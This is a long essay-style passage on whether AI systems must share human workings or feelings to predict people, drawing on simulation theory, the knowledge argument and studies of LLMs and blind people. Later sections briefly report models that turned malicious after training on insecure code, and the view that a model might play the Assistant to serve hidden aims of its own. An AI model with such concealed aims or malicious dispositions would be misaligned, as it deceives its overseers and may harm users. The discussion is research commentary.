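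*Rethinking Co-cognition*, a reply to Heal, argues that some proposals philosophers call simulation are obviously right and others quite controversial, and that it is pointless to ask whether a given mechanism "really is" simulation. This is sensible advice for anyone designing an AI system, because what matters for mimicry is which parts of a mind must resemble a human one before it can predict people, whatever we call the method.

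### The mimicry argument

An argument from simulation theory to process mimicry might go as follows:

1. Human thought is too intricate for anyone to write down as a theory.
2. The only compact way to predict human thought is to run something that works like it.
3. So an accurate human model must share the workings of human thought.

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, supports the claim about intricacy. She complains that the examples theory-theorists use are "invariably extremely trivial and schematic". Real reasoning depends on picking out the few background facts that matter from countless others. AI researchers have found it very hard to describe in general terms how this is done, a difficulty they call the frame problem. Maxi will not go to the box if he hears that dinner is ready, if he has just promised his mother to wait, or if there is a wasp on the lid. Nobody could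 list all such exceptions in advance, yet an adult who imagines being Maxi handles each one as it comes up. Theory-theorists have to suppose that young children have unknowingly mastered a solution that no scientist has managed to state. Heal suggests, but does not try to prove, that there may be no "humanly knowable" theory for working out what a person will conclude from her particular beliefs and desires.

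Gordon's work suggests another reason to think that likeness helps. If a stranger in a restaurant addresses us in a foreign language, he may want to ask us something and think we speak only that language, or he may want to impress us or make us laugh. Many other combinations of beliefs and desires would also explain what he did. Gordon thinks we choose the one that departs least from our own view of the world, a rule he calls "the principle of least pretending". This could be one of the shared assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, people must rely on when they judge each other's wants. An observer with a human mind would make that assumption without effort, because what seems natural to her usually seems natural to the person she is watching. A machine with a very different mind might find different explanations natural.

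### Benson-Tilsen's dilemma

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in 2023 about how people could understand AI. He thinks people understand each other largely because a goal, concept or skill in one mind has a near twin in another. A coffee cup means much the same to two people, for example, so each can follow what the other does with it. What a goal or concept leads someone to do depends on the rest of their mind, which he calls its context. Other people can predict the result because they have a similar context. Benson-Tilsen calls this "gemini modeling".

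If an AI's abilities came from very different sources, people would have no such context for its thoughts. They could still learn its habits by watching it, but Benson-Tilsen expects this shallow knowledge to fail when the AI begins to apply its abilities in a new kind of situation. Someone whose own mind had the same source of ability could still understand the AI there. Benson-Tilsen allows that people might come to understand an alien ability explicitly, as a scientist would, but he expects this to be harder than understanding one of their own abilities, which is already hard.

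Benson-Tilsen uses this account in what he calls a dilemma. An AI that can do nearly everything people can do either works internally as people do or does not, though he accepts that there are many degrees in between. If it does, he thinks developers could easily make it far more capable, for example by giving it room for many more ideas at once or by copying one thinker's most productive habits into ten thousand minds. Its abilities might then grow very fast. If it does not, he thinks developers will struggle to tell what it is trying to do, and so to make it pursue what they want. He adds that all of this might be wrong. In particular, norms such as those of law or mathematical proof might constrain what a mind does even if we do not understand how it works.

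Benson-Tilsen is writing about people who try to understand an AI. He does not infer that an AI very unlike people would have equal trouble understanding them. That inference has some force, because if the AI's concepts have no equivalents among people's, the reverse is also true. However, an AI can study far more records of human behaviour than people have of any new AI, and it may have more computing power. Human abilities also change slowly, whereas Benson-Tilsen is worried about a mind that keeps growing. The reversed argument is strongest when people meet circumstances that no record covers, which may happen more often as AI changes how they live.

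If the reversed argument is right, designers face a problem. To build an AI that understands people, they would have to make it work as people do, and Benson-Tilsen expects the abilities of that kind of AI to grow fastest.

### Whether an accurate model must share human workings

Heal may well be right that there is no humanly knowable theory of thinking, but a machine might still learn one that is too large or too strange for a person to know. Stich and Nichols point out that linguists had worked for three decades without producing a good grammar of even one natural language. Nobody concluded from this that speakers know no grammar, or that they judge sentences by simulating something. Language models have since learned to write grammatical sentences without being given the rules.

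The claim that only a human-like process could be compact is harder to assess. Some limit on size is reasonable, since Block's imaginary list of every sensible conversation would be too large to build, and a system that learns from limited records has to find regularities in them. But a model that has to fit in a data centre can be far larger than one that has to fit in a textbook. Brains and computers are also made of different materials, so the simplest process for a brain may not be the simplest for a computer.

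Simulation theorists often argue that their account is simpler because people already have minds and need no separate theory of minds. Stich and Nichols reply that a simulator also needs machinery to disconnect her decision-making, supply it with pretend inputs and interpret the results. They add that theory-theory, the rival view that people understand others by applying stored knowledge about minds, requires that knowledge (the "data base") but no new machinery to apply it (the "control mechanism"), since people already use such machinery to predict objects they cannot simulate.

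For an AI that does not think as people do, theory is the more economical approach. Such an AI has no human mind to use as a model, so it would have to acquire one and build the control machinery as well. It probably does have general machinery for learning about things unlike itself. The economy argument would apply to AI only if training had already given it human-like ways of thinking, as some expect of systems that learn by imitating people.

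Daniel Dennett raised an objection to simulation theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on how much physics he knows. He saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that people can simulate each other without a theory because they work in similar ways to each other, but not to bridges. This answer would not apply to an AI very unlike people. It would need either knowledge of people, as Dennett needs physics to predict the bridge, or some part that works as people do.

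Heal also argues that the ability to think about someone's thoughts extends the ability to think about whatever those thoughts concern. To predict what a chemist will conclude from an experiment, for example, we have to be able to reason about chemistry. This claim does not depend on what the brain reuses, and it seems right for much of what an assistant has to predict. But it requires shared abilities, not necessarily shared steps. We can use a calculator to predict what a careful accountant will get for a long sum, even though it adds very differently. To predict which sums a tired accountant will get wrong, we would need to know something about how people add, or at least which mistakes they make.

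This is a problem for the mimicry argument if Heal is also right about when we need simulation and when we need theory. She thinks we need simulation for the rational steps in someone's thinking, but where there is one correct answer, many different processes could reach it. Mimicking the human process would be most useful for predicting errors and quirks, and she leaves many of those to theory. Some important cases fall in between, such as deciding which facts are relevant or when the evidence is good enough. Reasonable minds could answer these questions differently, so a system that reasons as people do might be better at predicting people's answers.

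A faithful copy of human decision-making would also show quirks that nobody had yet discovered. It would prefer the rightmost garment even if its designers had never heard of the effect. But the designers would have to copy whatever produces the preference, which is difficult when they do not know it exists. A system that learned from sales records could pick up the same pattern without copying the cause, but it might fail in a shop with a different layout, where a good copy would still succeed.

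Even if an accurate model of humans has to share human workings, the model is only one part of an AI system, and the rest could work differently. An example that Heal uses for a different purpose illustrates this. She imagines predicting how other people's hearts will behave by experimenting on her own, temporarily disconnected from her body. If someone has climbed three flights of stairs, she feeds her heart the matching inputs and reads off 120 beats a minute. Since this sounds dangerous, she suggests that carrying a spare heart might be better. Someone who did so could predict other people's pulses without her own thinking becoming any more like the workings of a heart.

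In the same way, an AI could contain a component that reasons as people do, consult it for predictions, and choose its own actions by some other process. The component would involve process mimicry, but the system as a whole might not. Heal also imagines a spare mind, and suggests that it would count as a stored theory on Stich and Nichols's definitions, because the person using it to predict others would not be using their own decision-making. She doubts that much in the philosophy of mind depends on this distinction. It matters more in engineering, because a system that uses the same machinery to predict people and to decide may pick up their biases in its own decisions. A separate component makes it easier to keep the system's predictions apart from its decisions. The component would still need machinery to supply it with the right inputs, which Stich and Nichols expect to be difficult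 to build even for a mind that simulates with its own decision-making.

Resemblance to people in general may also mislead a system about a particular person. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher objects that people's motives and beliefs vary so much that using our own minds to simulate others may tell us only what we would do in their situation. Simulation theorists answer that people see and reason in broadly similar ways, and that the mistakes Gallagher describes are egocentric errors that people really make. This is a good defence of simulation theory as an account of human psychology, but it also means that the method would build those errors into an AI that is meant to be accurate. An assistant that simulated the daughter with the scan report might assume that she knows what "metastatic" means because the assistant does.

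A simulator can correct for such differences if it notices them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of predicting how an acquaintance will vote when one candidate seems obviously better to us. We might recall things she has said, or how she dresses and what she eats, and try to imagine being someone like that. But to choose the right adjustments, we have to know how such details relate to people's politics, and we don't know that just by being human. A system that serves millions of people would have to make such adjustments for nearly all of them, so even one that worked exactly like a person would need to learn a great deal about how people differ.

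## Whether feelings can be modelled by a system that may not have them

A machine might reason through a grieving woman's situation exactly as she does without feeling any grief. Nobody has established whether any current AI system feels anything. Some philosophers hold that a being without feelings would lack knowledge that no amount of information could supply, because we learn what an experience is like only by having it. If they are right, an accurate model of people might require shared experience, but only if the missing knowledge would change any of the model's predictions.

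### The case that experience has to be had

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, proposes that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening for echoes, and a scientist can study how this works in as much detail as she likes. But if she imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, she learns only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. Nagel concludes that we can form only a "schematic" idea of a bat's experience. We may believe that a bat feels some version of pain or hunger without being able to conceive how either feels to it.

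Nagel thinks that one person can often know how another feels, but only if she is similar enough to take up the other's point of view. The more they differ, the less she will succeed. He says, for example, that he cannot access the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. He also imagines Martians who learn more about the human brain than we ever will and still cannot conceive what it is like to be human. An AI that had read everything about people but felt nothing would be in a similar position.

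Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, argues for the stronger conclusion that some facts are not physical. He imagines Mary, a scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including exactly how light from the sky leads people to call it blue. Jackson finds it obvious that when she leaves the room and sees colours, she learns something new about what people experience. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concludes that what she learns is not one of them. He thinks the argument also works for bodily sensations, and that a complete physical description of a brain would leave out "the hurtfulness of pains".

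*Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) applies a similar idea to the biggest decisions in people's lives. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what only that experience could teach and also changes what they most care about. Her imaginary example is becoming a vampire, and her main real one is becoming a parent. Parents can tell a childless woman what having a baby was like for them, and researchers can estimate how much joy and stress she should expect, but Paul thinks neither can tell her what her own life as a parent would be like. Paul invites readers to describe the sky without colour words, as they would have to for someone who had never seen colour.

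Grief probably belongs in the same class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the end of a long, intimate relationship as transformative, especially for someone whose identity revolved around the other person. *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) extends Paul's account to harmful experiences and adds that many transformations happen gradually. So the daughter whose father is dying may be unable to know what losing him will be like. A friend whose parents are both alive would know no more about it than a machine. On Paul's view, even a friend who had lost her own father could not tell the daughter what it will be like for her, and neither could an assistant that had somehow grieved.

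### The ability reply

David Lewis agreed that lessons cannot teach anyone what an experience is like, but he denied that the pupil lacks information. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he used the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. Someone who tastes it gains the ability to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict her own behaviour by imagining situations that involve it. She can tell, for instance, whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis credits Laurence Nemirow with setting out this reply in a 1979 dissertation.

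Lewis imagines a machine that combines two devices. One is a data bank, which stores the information people give it and draws inferences from it. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine might not be able to make a template from a description. In that case, a full description of a pattern it has never encountered would give it all the information about the pattern, but not the ability to recognise it. Encountering the pattern would give it that ability and no new information. Lewis suggests that people may work in much the same way.

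An engineer could try to give a machine the ability that Lewis's device lacks. Software can already turn a written description into a picture and compare the picture with what a camera records. The equivalent for grief is less clear. A program could build a template of how grieving people talk and look, but the template would match the signs of grief in others, whereas a bereaved person also recognises her own grief when it returns.

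Jackson later abandoned the knowledge argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he came to think that in our world one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical facts. An AI might be unable to make that deduction, however, and so still lack the knowledge in practice. There may also be intermediate cases. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) argues that Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, still knew something about what tasting it is like, because such knowledge ranges from approximate to exact. Nagel also allows for approximate knowledge. Blind people can detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and he thinks that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar.

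### Which predictions depend on the feeling

Another of Jackson's examples shows more clearly what follows for prediction. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. He can sort a batch of ripe tomatoes into two piles, and if someone shuffles them out of his sight, he sorts them into the same piles again. Scientists find that his eyes separate two groups of wavelengths. Jackson supposes that they know everything about Fred's body and behaviour, including what he is disposed to do, and argues that they still don't know what the extra colour is like.

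If the scientists know all that, they can predict how Fred will sort the next batch. With an instrument that measures wavelengths, they could sort it for him. They can also predict what he will say about the two colours, including that the colours look as different to him as yellow and blue. The knowledge they lack would not improve any prediction of what he does or says.

The same reasoning applies to pain. A system with enough information could predict how a patient will rate his pain out of ten, whether he will ask for more morphine, and whether he will call the pain burning or dull. If Jackson's original argument is sound, the system still would not know how the pain feels, but its predictions would be just as accurate.

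No real system has complete information, however, so the abilities that Lewis describes are useful. Someone who gets migraines can imagine sitting in a brightly lit waiting room and predict that another sufferer will want to leave. A system that has never had a migraine needs records of such patients, or a theory that connects migraine with light. For common conditions it will have plenty of both. But if a new drug caused a sensation that nobody had described before, the first volunteer to take it could probably predict better than any machine what the second would find hard to bear.

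Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, tried to measure when earlier knowledge is enough. Someone who knows the tastes of avocado, raspberry and milkshake can probably imagine an avocado-raspberry milkshake, but a colour-blind person cannot imagine red by combining familiar colours. The researchers' test compares how quickly two programs learn. The first learns to act in one environment and then has to adapt when its observations change. The, second, a control, starts with the same learned rules in scrambled order, which makes them useless. If the first program adapts no faster than the control, its earlier knowledge did not help, and the researchers classify the new experience as transformative in what it teaches.

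The researchers tested this with a program that had learned to identify objects in a flat, two-dimensional world. Every object there looks like a line, so the program had to move around it to see whether the line's length changed, as it does for a square but not for a circle. When the program was given three-dimensional vision, it effectively had to learn from scratch. When it was only given access to more of the flat world, its earlier knowledge helped. The researchers regard the difference as one of degree.

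They use "knowledge" in this test to mean a set of rules for acting, so the result concerns abilities like those Lewis describes and has no bearing on Jackson's further facts. The program also gained a new kind of input, which need not have involved any feeling. This suggests that a system with the right data could acquire some of what experience teaches, but it doesn't show that written accounts of pain are the right data.

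Some answers about pain can't be checked against a later report from the patient. Suppose the father is unconscious and near death, and the daughter asks whether he is suffering. A system can learn how nurses interpret a grimace, but if the nurses are wrong about unconscious patients, he will never correct them. A nurse can't check her answer either, but she knows from her own case that a grimace can go with pain. A system without feelings would have to rely on what people say about that connection.

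### What people blind from birth know about colour

Nagel ended his essay with a more hopeful proposal, an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences in terms that beings incapable of them could understand. He suggested that researchers might begin by trying to explain sight to a person blind from birth. He saw little use in analogies such as comparing red to the sound of a trumpet, but he thought the structure of an experience might be easier to convey, even though something would be left out.

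People blind from birth hear about colour all their lives, so psychologists can measure how much of its structure they have learned. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They are less sure about the colours of particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people to sort 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The correlation between the two groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 means perfect agreement. Sighted people put pigs with flamingos because both are pink, and polar bears with sheep and swans because all three are white, but the blind participants' piles showed no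 such groups.

Colour was also the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and her co-authors think blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. But this does not help with colour, since crows and swans are both birds. It also misses exceptions, such as the skin of elephants, rhinos, hippos and pigs, which only the sighted participants separated from that of other land animals.

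A later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), examined colour in more detail. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half of the blind participants, but nearly all the sighted ones, gave yellow as a common colour for bananas. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour and were less sure about two books. The two groups also made similar judgments about objects from an imaginary island, such as gems used for power, which nobody could have seen or heard described.

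Someone can have a good understanding of why things have colours and still be wrong about which colours they have. Rosen reports in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* that some blind participants thought polar bears were black, because black absorbs heat. An assistant that had learned about grief only from text might make a similar mistake. It could sensibly suggest that a widower avoids his kitchen because his wife used to cook there, when he actually avoids it because she collapsed there.

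Language models trained only on text are a closer comparison for an assistant that may not have feelings than blind people, who lack only one sense and have feelings of their own.

### What language models can learn about the senses

In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues published *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked several GPT models, all now old, to rate how similar pairs of sensations were, using written descriptions of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the models' ratings alone, as well as the spiral of musical pitch, on which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, but this gave it no clear advantage on colour.

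*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared a text-only version of GPT-4 with 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people. GPT-4 and the participants estimated how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours would be useful for one object but not for the other, as with a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. The researchers calculated how well the groups agreed on the number of colours and on the difference within each pair.

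| Comparison | Number of colours | Difference within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the figures for the number of colours are averages of individual people's correlations, while those for the differences compare whole groups. Like people, GPT-4 gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. It was much less successful at estimating the size of the difference in each pair, and its correlation of 0.23 with sighted people was not statistically significant. With only 30 pairs, these figures are imprecise. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and blind people learn about colour from language in partly different ways. They leave open whether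 the model has something like a theory of why objects are colourful or relies on its huge store of text.

Asked to explain its answer for the instruction manual, GPT-4 began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It had never seen a manual, but it had learned to produce the kind of sentence sighted people write. A language model's claim to know how grief feels is therefore weak evidence that it does, although this does not show that the claim is false.

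These results make it likely that models can also learn much of the structure of emotions from text, such as which feelings resemble each other and what tends to cause them. People write a great deal about grief, probably much more than about how many colours a manual has. But anyone can settle a disagreement about a manual by looking at it, whereas the best available check on a feeling is usually the person's own report. Many tests of emotional understanding do not use such reports.

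### Typical feelings and one person's feelings

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests. The questions describe a situation and ask, for example, what the person in it most likely feels or how best to respond. The models chose the correct answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

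In such a test the person in the story is fictional, so nobody can ask her how she feels. The test's designers choose the correct answer using a theory of emotion, expert judgment, or majority opinion. A high score shows that a model can predict what people typically feel, or at least what the designers believe they feel. Such predictions are useful but can be wrong about an individual.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 people whose fathers die after a long illness mainly feel sad, and the other 30 mainly feel relieved. A test question asking how such a person feels would probably count "sad" as correct. A model that always answered "sad" would get full marks but misjudge the 30 who feel relieved. To do better, it would have to detect what distinguishes them, perhaps that they had nursed their fathers for years, or that they mention sleep more often than the funeral.

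Group averages can hide errors of this kind. When Kim, Elli and Bedny had people rank animals by size, the blind group's average ranking was nearly identical to the sighted group's. Yet individual blind participants agreed with a reference group of sighted people 50% of the time on average, compared with 81% for sighted participants.

Research on *empathic accuracy* uses a stricter test. In the psychologist William Ickes's method, two people are filmed talking. Each then watches the recording and notes what they were thinking and feeling at particular moments. An observer guesses those thoughts and feelings, and the researchers score the guesses against the notes. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, used a simpler version with written messages. People described a situation they were dealing with, and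 a chatbot inferred their emotions more accurately than human readers did. The readers were strangers who had only the text, so a friend, or a nurse who could see the writer's face, might have done better than the chatbot.

Self-reports can also be wrong because, as Nagel notes, people are not infallible about their own experience. The daughter's brother might sincerely say that he is fine when he is not. A system that learned to match such reports perfectly would reproduce his mistake.

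Sofroniew and colleagues looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found representations of emotion concepts, which suggests that a model can have more than a stock of suitable phrases. A system needs some such representation to predict feelings. But a model could represent fear clearly and still attribute it to a user who is only impatient, so researchers also need to compare its attributions with what users report.

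Such a finding also wouldn't settle whether the model feels anything. Nagel argues that we could ascribe the same functional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing, though he adds that such robots may be impossible. Functionalists would disagree, but even on their view, researchers would have to show that the model has every relevant function of fear.

### Whether empathy requires feeling

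Some writers think that understanding of this kind falls short of empathy, however accurate it is. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather make this case for medicine in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022). They accept that AI may recognise and label emotions, but they hold that it cannot feel anything in response to a patient. They think doctors need to have such feelings, partly because the feelings direct their attention to what matters to the patient. For example, when the daughter hears the prognosis and says only "I see", a doctor may feel uneasy and stop to ask what she has understood. Anat Perry's objection in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) is mainly about what empathy means to the person who receives it. She argues that people have limited time and emotional energy, so when someone spends them on us, we learn that we matter to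 that person. Comfort from a machine doesn't show us this, because a machine that can comfort millions of people at once gives up nothing to comfort one more.

The point about attention is a claim about accuracy, so researchers can test it. If feeling is necessary for noticing what matters to patients, a system without it should be worse than good clinicians at identifying what patients say mattered to them. The best support for the claim is probably the evidence about disgust in Huntington's disease, but even those patients can recognise disgust from signs other than faces. An AI may also learn to use signs that people overlook. For example, it could learn from thousands of conversations that a flat "I see" often means the listener has stopped taking anything in. A doctor's feelings can also mislead her, for instance if the daughter reminds her of her own sister. Yin and colleagues' result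 counts somewhat against the claim as well, though reading a short message is much easier than caring for a patient over several months.

Perry's argument does not depend on how accurately AI models people. Yin and colleagues found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. A better model of the recipient would not remove the second effect, which depends on who she thinks wrote the message. The effect may weaken as people get used to such systems, but it does not show that they are wrong to care about this. Someone who is grieving may reasonably want the company of a person who is sad with her, just as she may want her brother at the funeral even if he has nothing useful to say.

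What recipients value can still affect accuracy indirectly. A patient who thinks nobody is moved by what she says may say less, which gives the system less information. Other patients may tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a doctor. Designers might be tempted to increase disclosure by having the assistant claim to share the patient's sadness. That would be a lie if the assistant has no feelings, and if nobody knows whether it has any, its designers still couldn't support the claim.

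## Imitation of people by predicting what they say and do

When a language model writes that it is sorry for someone's loss, it draws mostly on what it learned by predicting human text. Developers needed a very large record of what people have written to train it this way, but they did not need a theory of grief or a machine that grieves. Researchers disagree about whether such training makes a system resemble the people it predicts, and about whether a system that acted on its predictions would be as safe as a person.

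### How prediction produces a human model

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability q, its *loss* is −ln(q). The loss is 0 if the model gave that token 100%, 0.69 if it gave it 50%, and 4.61 if it gave it 1%. Pretraining adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

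Information about people helps a model predict what they will say. In a hypothetical collection of hospital transcripts, half the relatives who hear bad news are angry and half are frightened. An angry relative's next word is "why" 90% of the time and "how" 10% of the time, and for a frightened relative the percentages are reversed. A model that ignores mood can do no better than give each word 50%, so its average loss is 0.69. If it were always given the correct mood, its average loss would be only 0.33. If it instead inferred the mood from the earlier conversation and was right 80% of the time, it would give the more likely word 74% and have an average loss of 0.57. More accurate inferences about mood lower the loss, so training favours them even if nobody has labelled the relatives' moods.

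Sofroniew and colleagues expect language models to represent emotions for this reason, since a frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make the same argument about beliefs and desires. They quote a story completed by a version of Claude that had only been pretrained, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that the model could not write this without representing what Linda and David want and believe. One story is weak evidence, because stories about rivals at work are common and the model might have followed a familiar plot. The argument from the loss is stronger, because remembering plots helps little with a story that combines familiar elements in a new way.

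By the same argument, prediction can miss some hidden causes, because training rewards a model for learning about a cause only if it affects the text. If two relatives feel differently but always write the same words, distinguishing their feelings doesn't improve the model's predictions. Nor does separating wants from mistakes when both explanations predict the same choices, as with the woman who orders cake. Text records more than lunch orders do, since people also write about their regrets, but the model learns what people say they regret, which may differ from what they actually regret.

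To write text with a predictive model, a program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *When can a mimic surprise you?* uses the word "mimic" for this combination of a predictor and a generator. Each choice affects later ones, so once the program has picked an angry remark for a character, the model will predict more anger from that character. If the predictions were perfect, the text would show the same patterns as human text, which would be complete output mimicry. Developers can turn such a model into a rudimentary assistant without further training by giving it a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and letting it continue the assistant's part.

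### Predicting people and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person is harder than being one. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the page could choose 59 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,599. A model that reads the line from left to right sees 3,599 first and has to find its factors, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are long. Similarly, a person can spend days writing a paragraph that the model has to predict word by word as it reads.

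Human error is another example. A system that predicts a tired accountant has to work out which mistakes she will make, whereas she makes them without trying. If it then imitated her, it would reproduce her mistakes without being prone to them itself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models trained this way ended up thinking as people do. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests instead that a system that learns to imitate human decisions will approximate the process behind them.

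Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that its title is about what the models are, while its argument is only about what developers train them to do. One added that if Yudkowsky means that models think differently, it hardly matters whether their task is harder. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are also predictors in a sense, because brains predict what the senses will report next. Calling a person a predictor does little to explain how they think, and the same is true of calling a model a "next-token predictor". Yudkowsky's examples do show that the loss does not stop falling when an AI system's model of people is as accurate as people's understanding of themselves, so training could in principle reward a more accurate model of people than any person has.

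In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a language model to an actress who has to learn to predict every drunk in a particular bar as an individual. Parts of her brain might become good at acting drunk, but nobody would expect her to get drunk. If she did, her predictions would get worse, perhaps because she confused drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would undo the change that made her drunk.

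They also consider whether a model might predict anger by becoming angry, as people partly do. They answer, much as Heal and Goldman answered Dennett about the suspension bridge, that people can use their own brains as templates for one another, but a language model starts out unlike anyone it has to predict. They doubt that simulation would be efficient, since a good predictor often has to keep several possibilities open at once. They add that even a predictor that ran a simulation would not usually become what it simulated.

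Drunkenness is a convenient example for them because it makes people worse at nearly everything. Anger or grief don't necessarily make people worse at prediction, and someone who is slightly sad may understand a sad letter better. A model that starts out unlike people may become more like them, since training changes how it works. Even if the whole model never becomes angry, it could contain a component that works much like an angry mind, as in Heal's example of a spare heart.

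The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly support the comparison. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's emotion representations follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text. By themselves they do not track any one character's mood, though the model can work it out by looking back at earlier text. But these representations also influence what the assistant prefers. Strengthening the "blissful" representation while the model read about certain activities raised those activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual version of the Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over some alternative half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these preferences belong to the character and are not evidence about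 the actress.

### What post-training changes

A pretrained model predicts the words of whoever is speaking. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that post-training mainly refines the model's representation of one character, which they call the Assistant. Developers reinforce helpful and accurate replies. Each reply is evidence about the character who gives it, so training on it should make the Assistant more like someone who would say it.

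This would explain some odd results. After researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, the models also expressed a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because giving users what they ask for is not a sign of malice. Models also show human habits that nobody trained them to have. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

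Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the model might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only to serve them. Supporters of this view picture the model as a masked shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. At the other extreme, the model might be more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Human-like behaviour from the Assistant does little to settle which view is right, because it would be expected under both.

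Post-training also optimizes the model for something other than imitation. Developers may reward an explanation clearer than any doctor would have given, or a correct proof that no person would have found. The resulting system still contains a model of people, but its outputs are no longer simply predictions of what a person would say.

### The block-stacking robot

Someone might still want a system that only imitates. *Against mimicry* explains that a perfect copycat would never do anything its user wouldn't do, so it would not plot to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano argues that an imperfect copycat offers no such guarantee, and he uses numbers in a block-stacking example to show why.

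In Christiano's example, a person succeeds at a task in three seconds 95% of the time and otherwise fails. A robot can fail in the same way, but it needs ten seconds to succeed. Christiano claims that, by several measures, the robot imitates the person best if it never succeeds.

One measure is how often the person and the robot would do the same thing. The person succeeds only by acting fast and the robot only by acting slowly, so they match only when both fail. This has probability 0.05 × (1 − p), where p is the robot's chance of success. It is 5% if the robot always fails, but only 0.25% if the robot succeeds as often as the person does.

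Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has two directions. To measure how far the robot's behaviour is from the person's, we take each thing the robot does and multiply its probability by the logarithm of that probability divided by the person's. The sum is

p × ln(p / 0) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.05)

If the robot ever succeeds, the sum is infinite, because the person never succeeds slowly. If the robot always fails, it is ln(1 / 0.05), or about 3.0. So Christiano is right about this direction.

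The divergence in the other direction weights each outcome by how often the person produces it. The sum then contains the term 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0), because the robot never succeeds fast. That term is infinite whatever p is, so this direction can't rank the robot's options. But suppose the robot succeeded fast once in a thousand attempts. The divergence would be 6.36 if it failed in all the others and 6.51 if it succeeded slowly in 95% of attempts, so failing in all the others would again be slightly better by this measure. This matters for pretraining, where a model's average loss is the divergence in this direction plus a constant.

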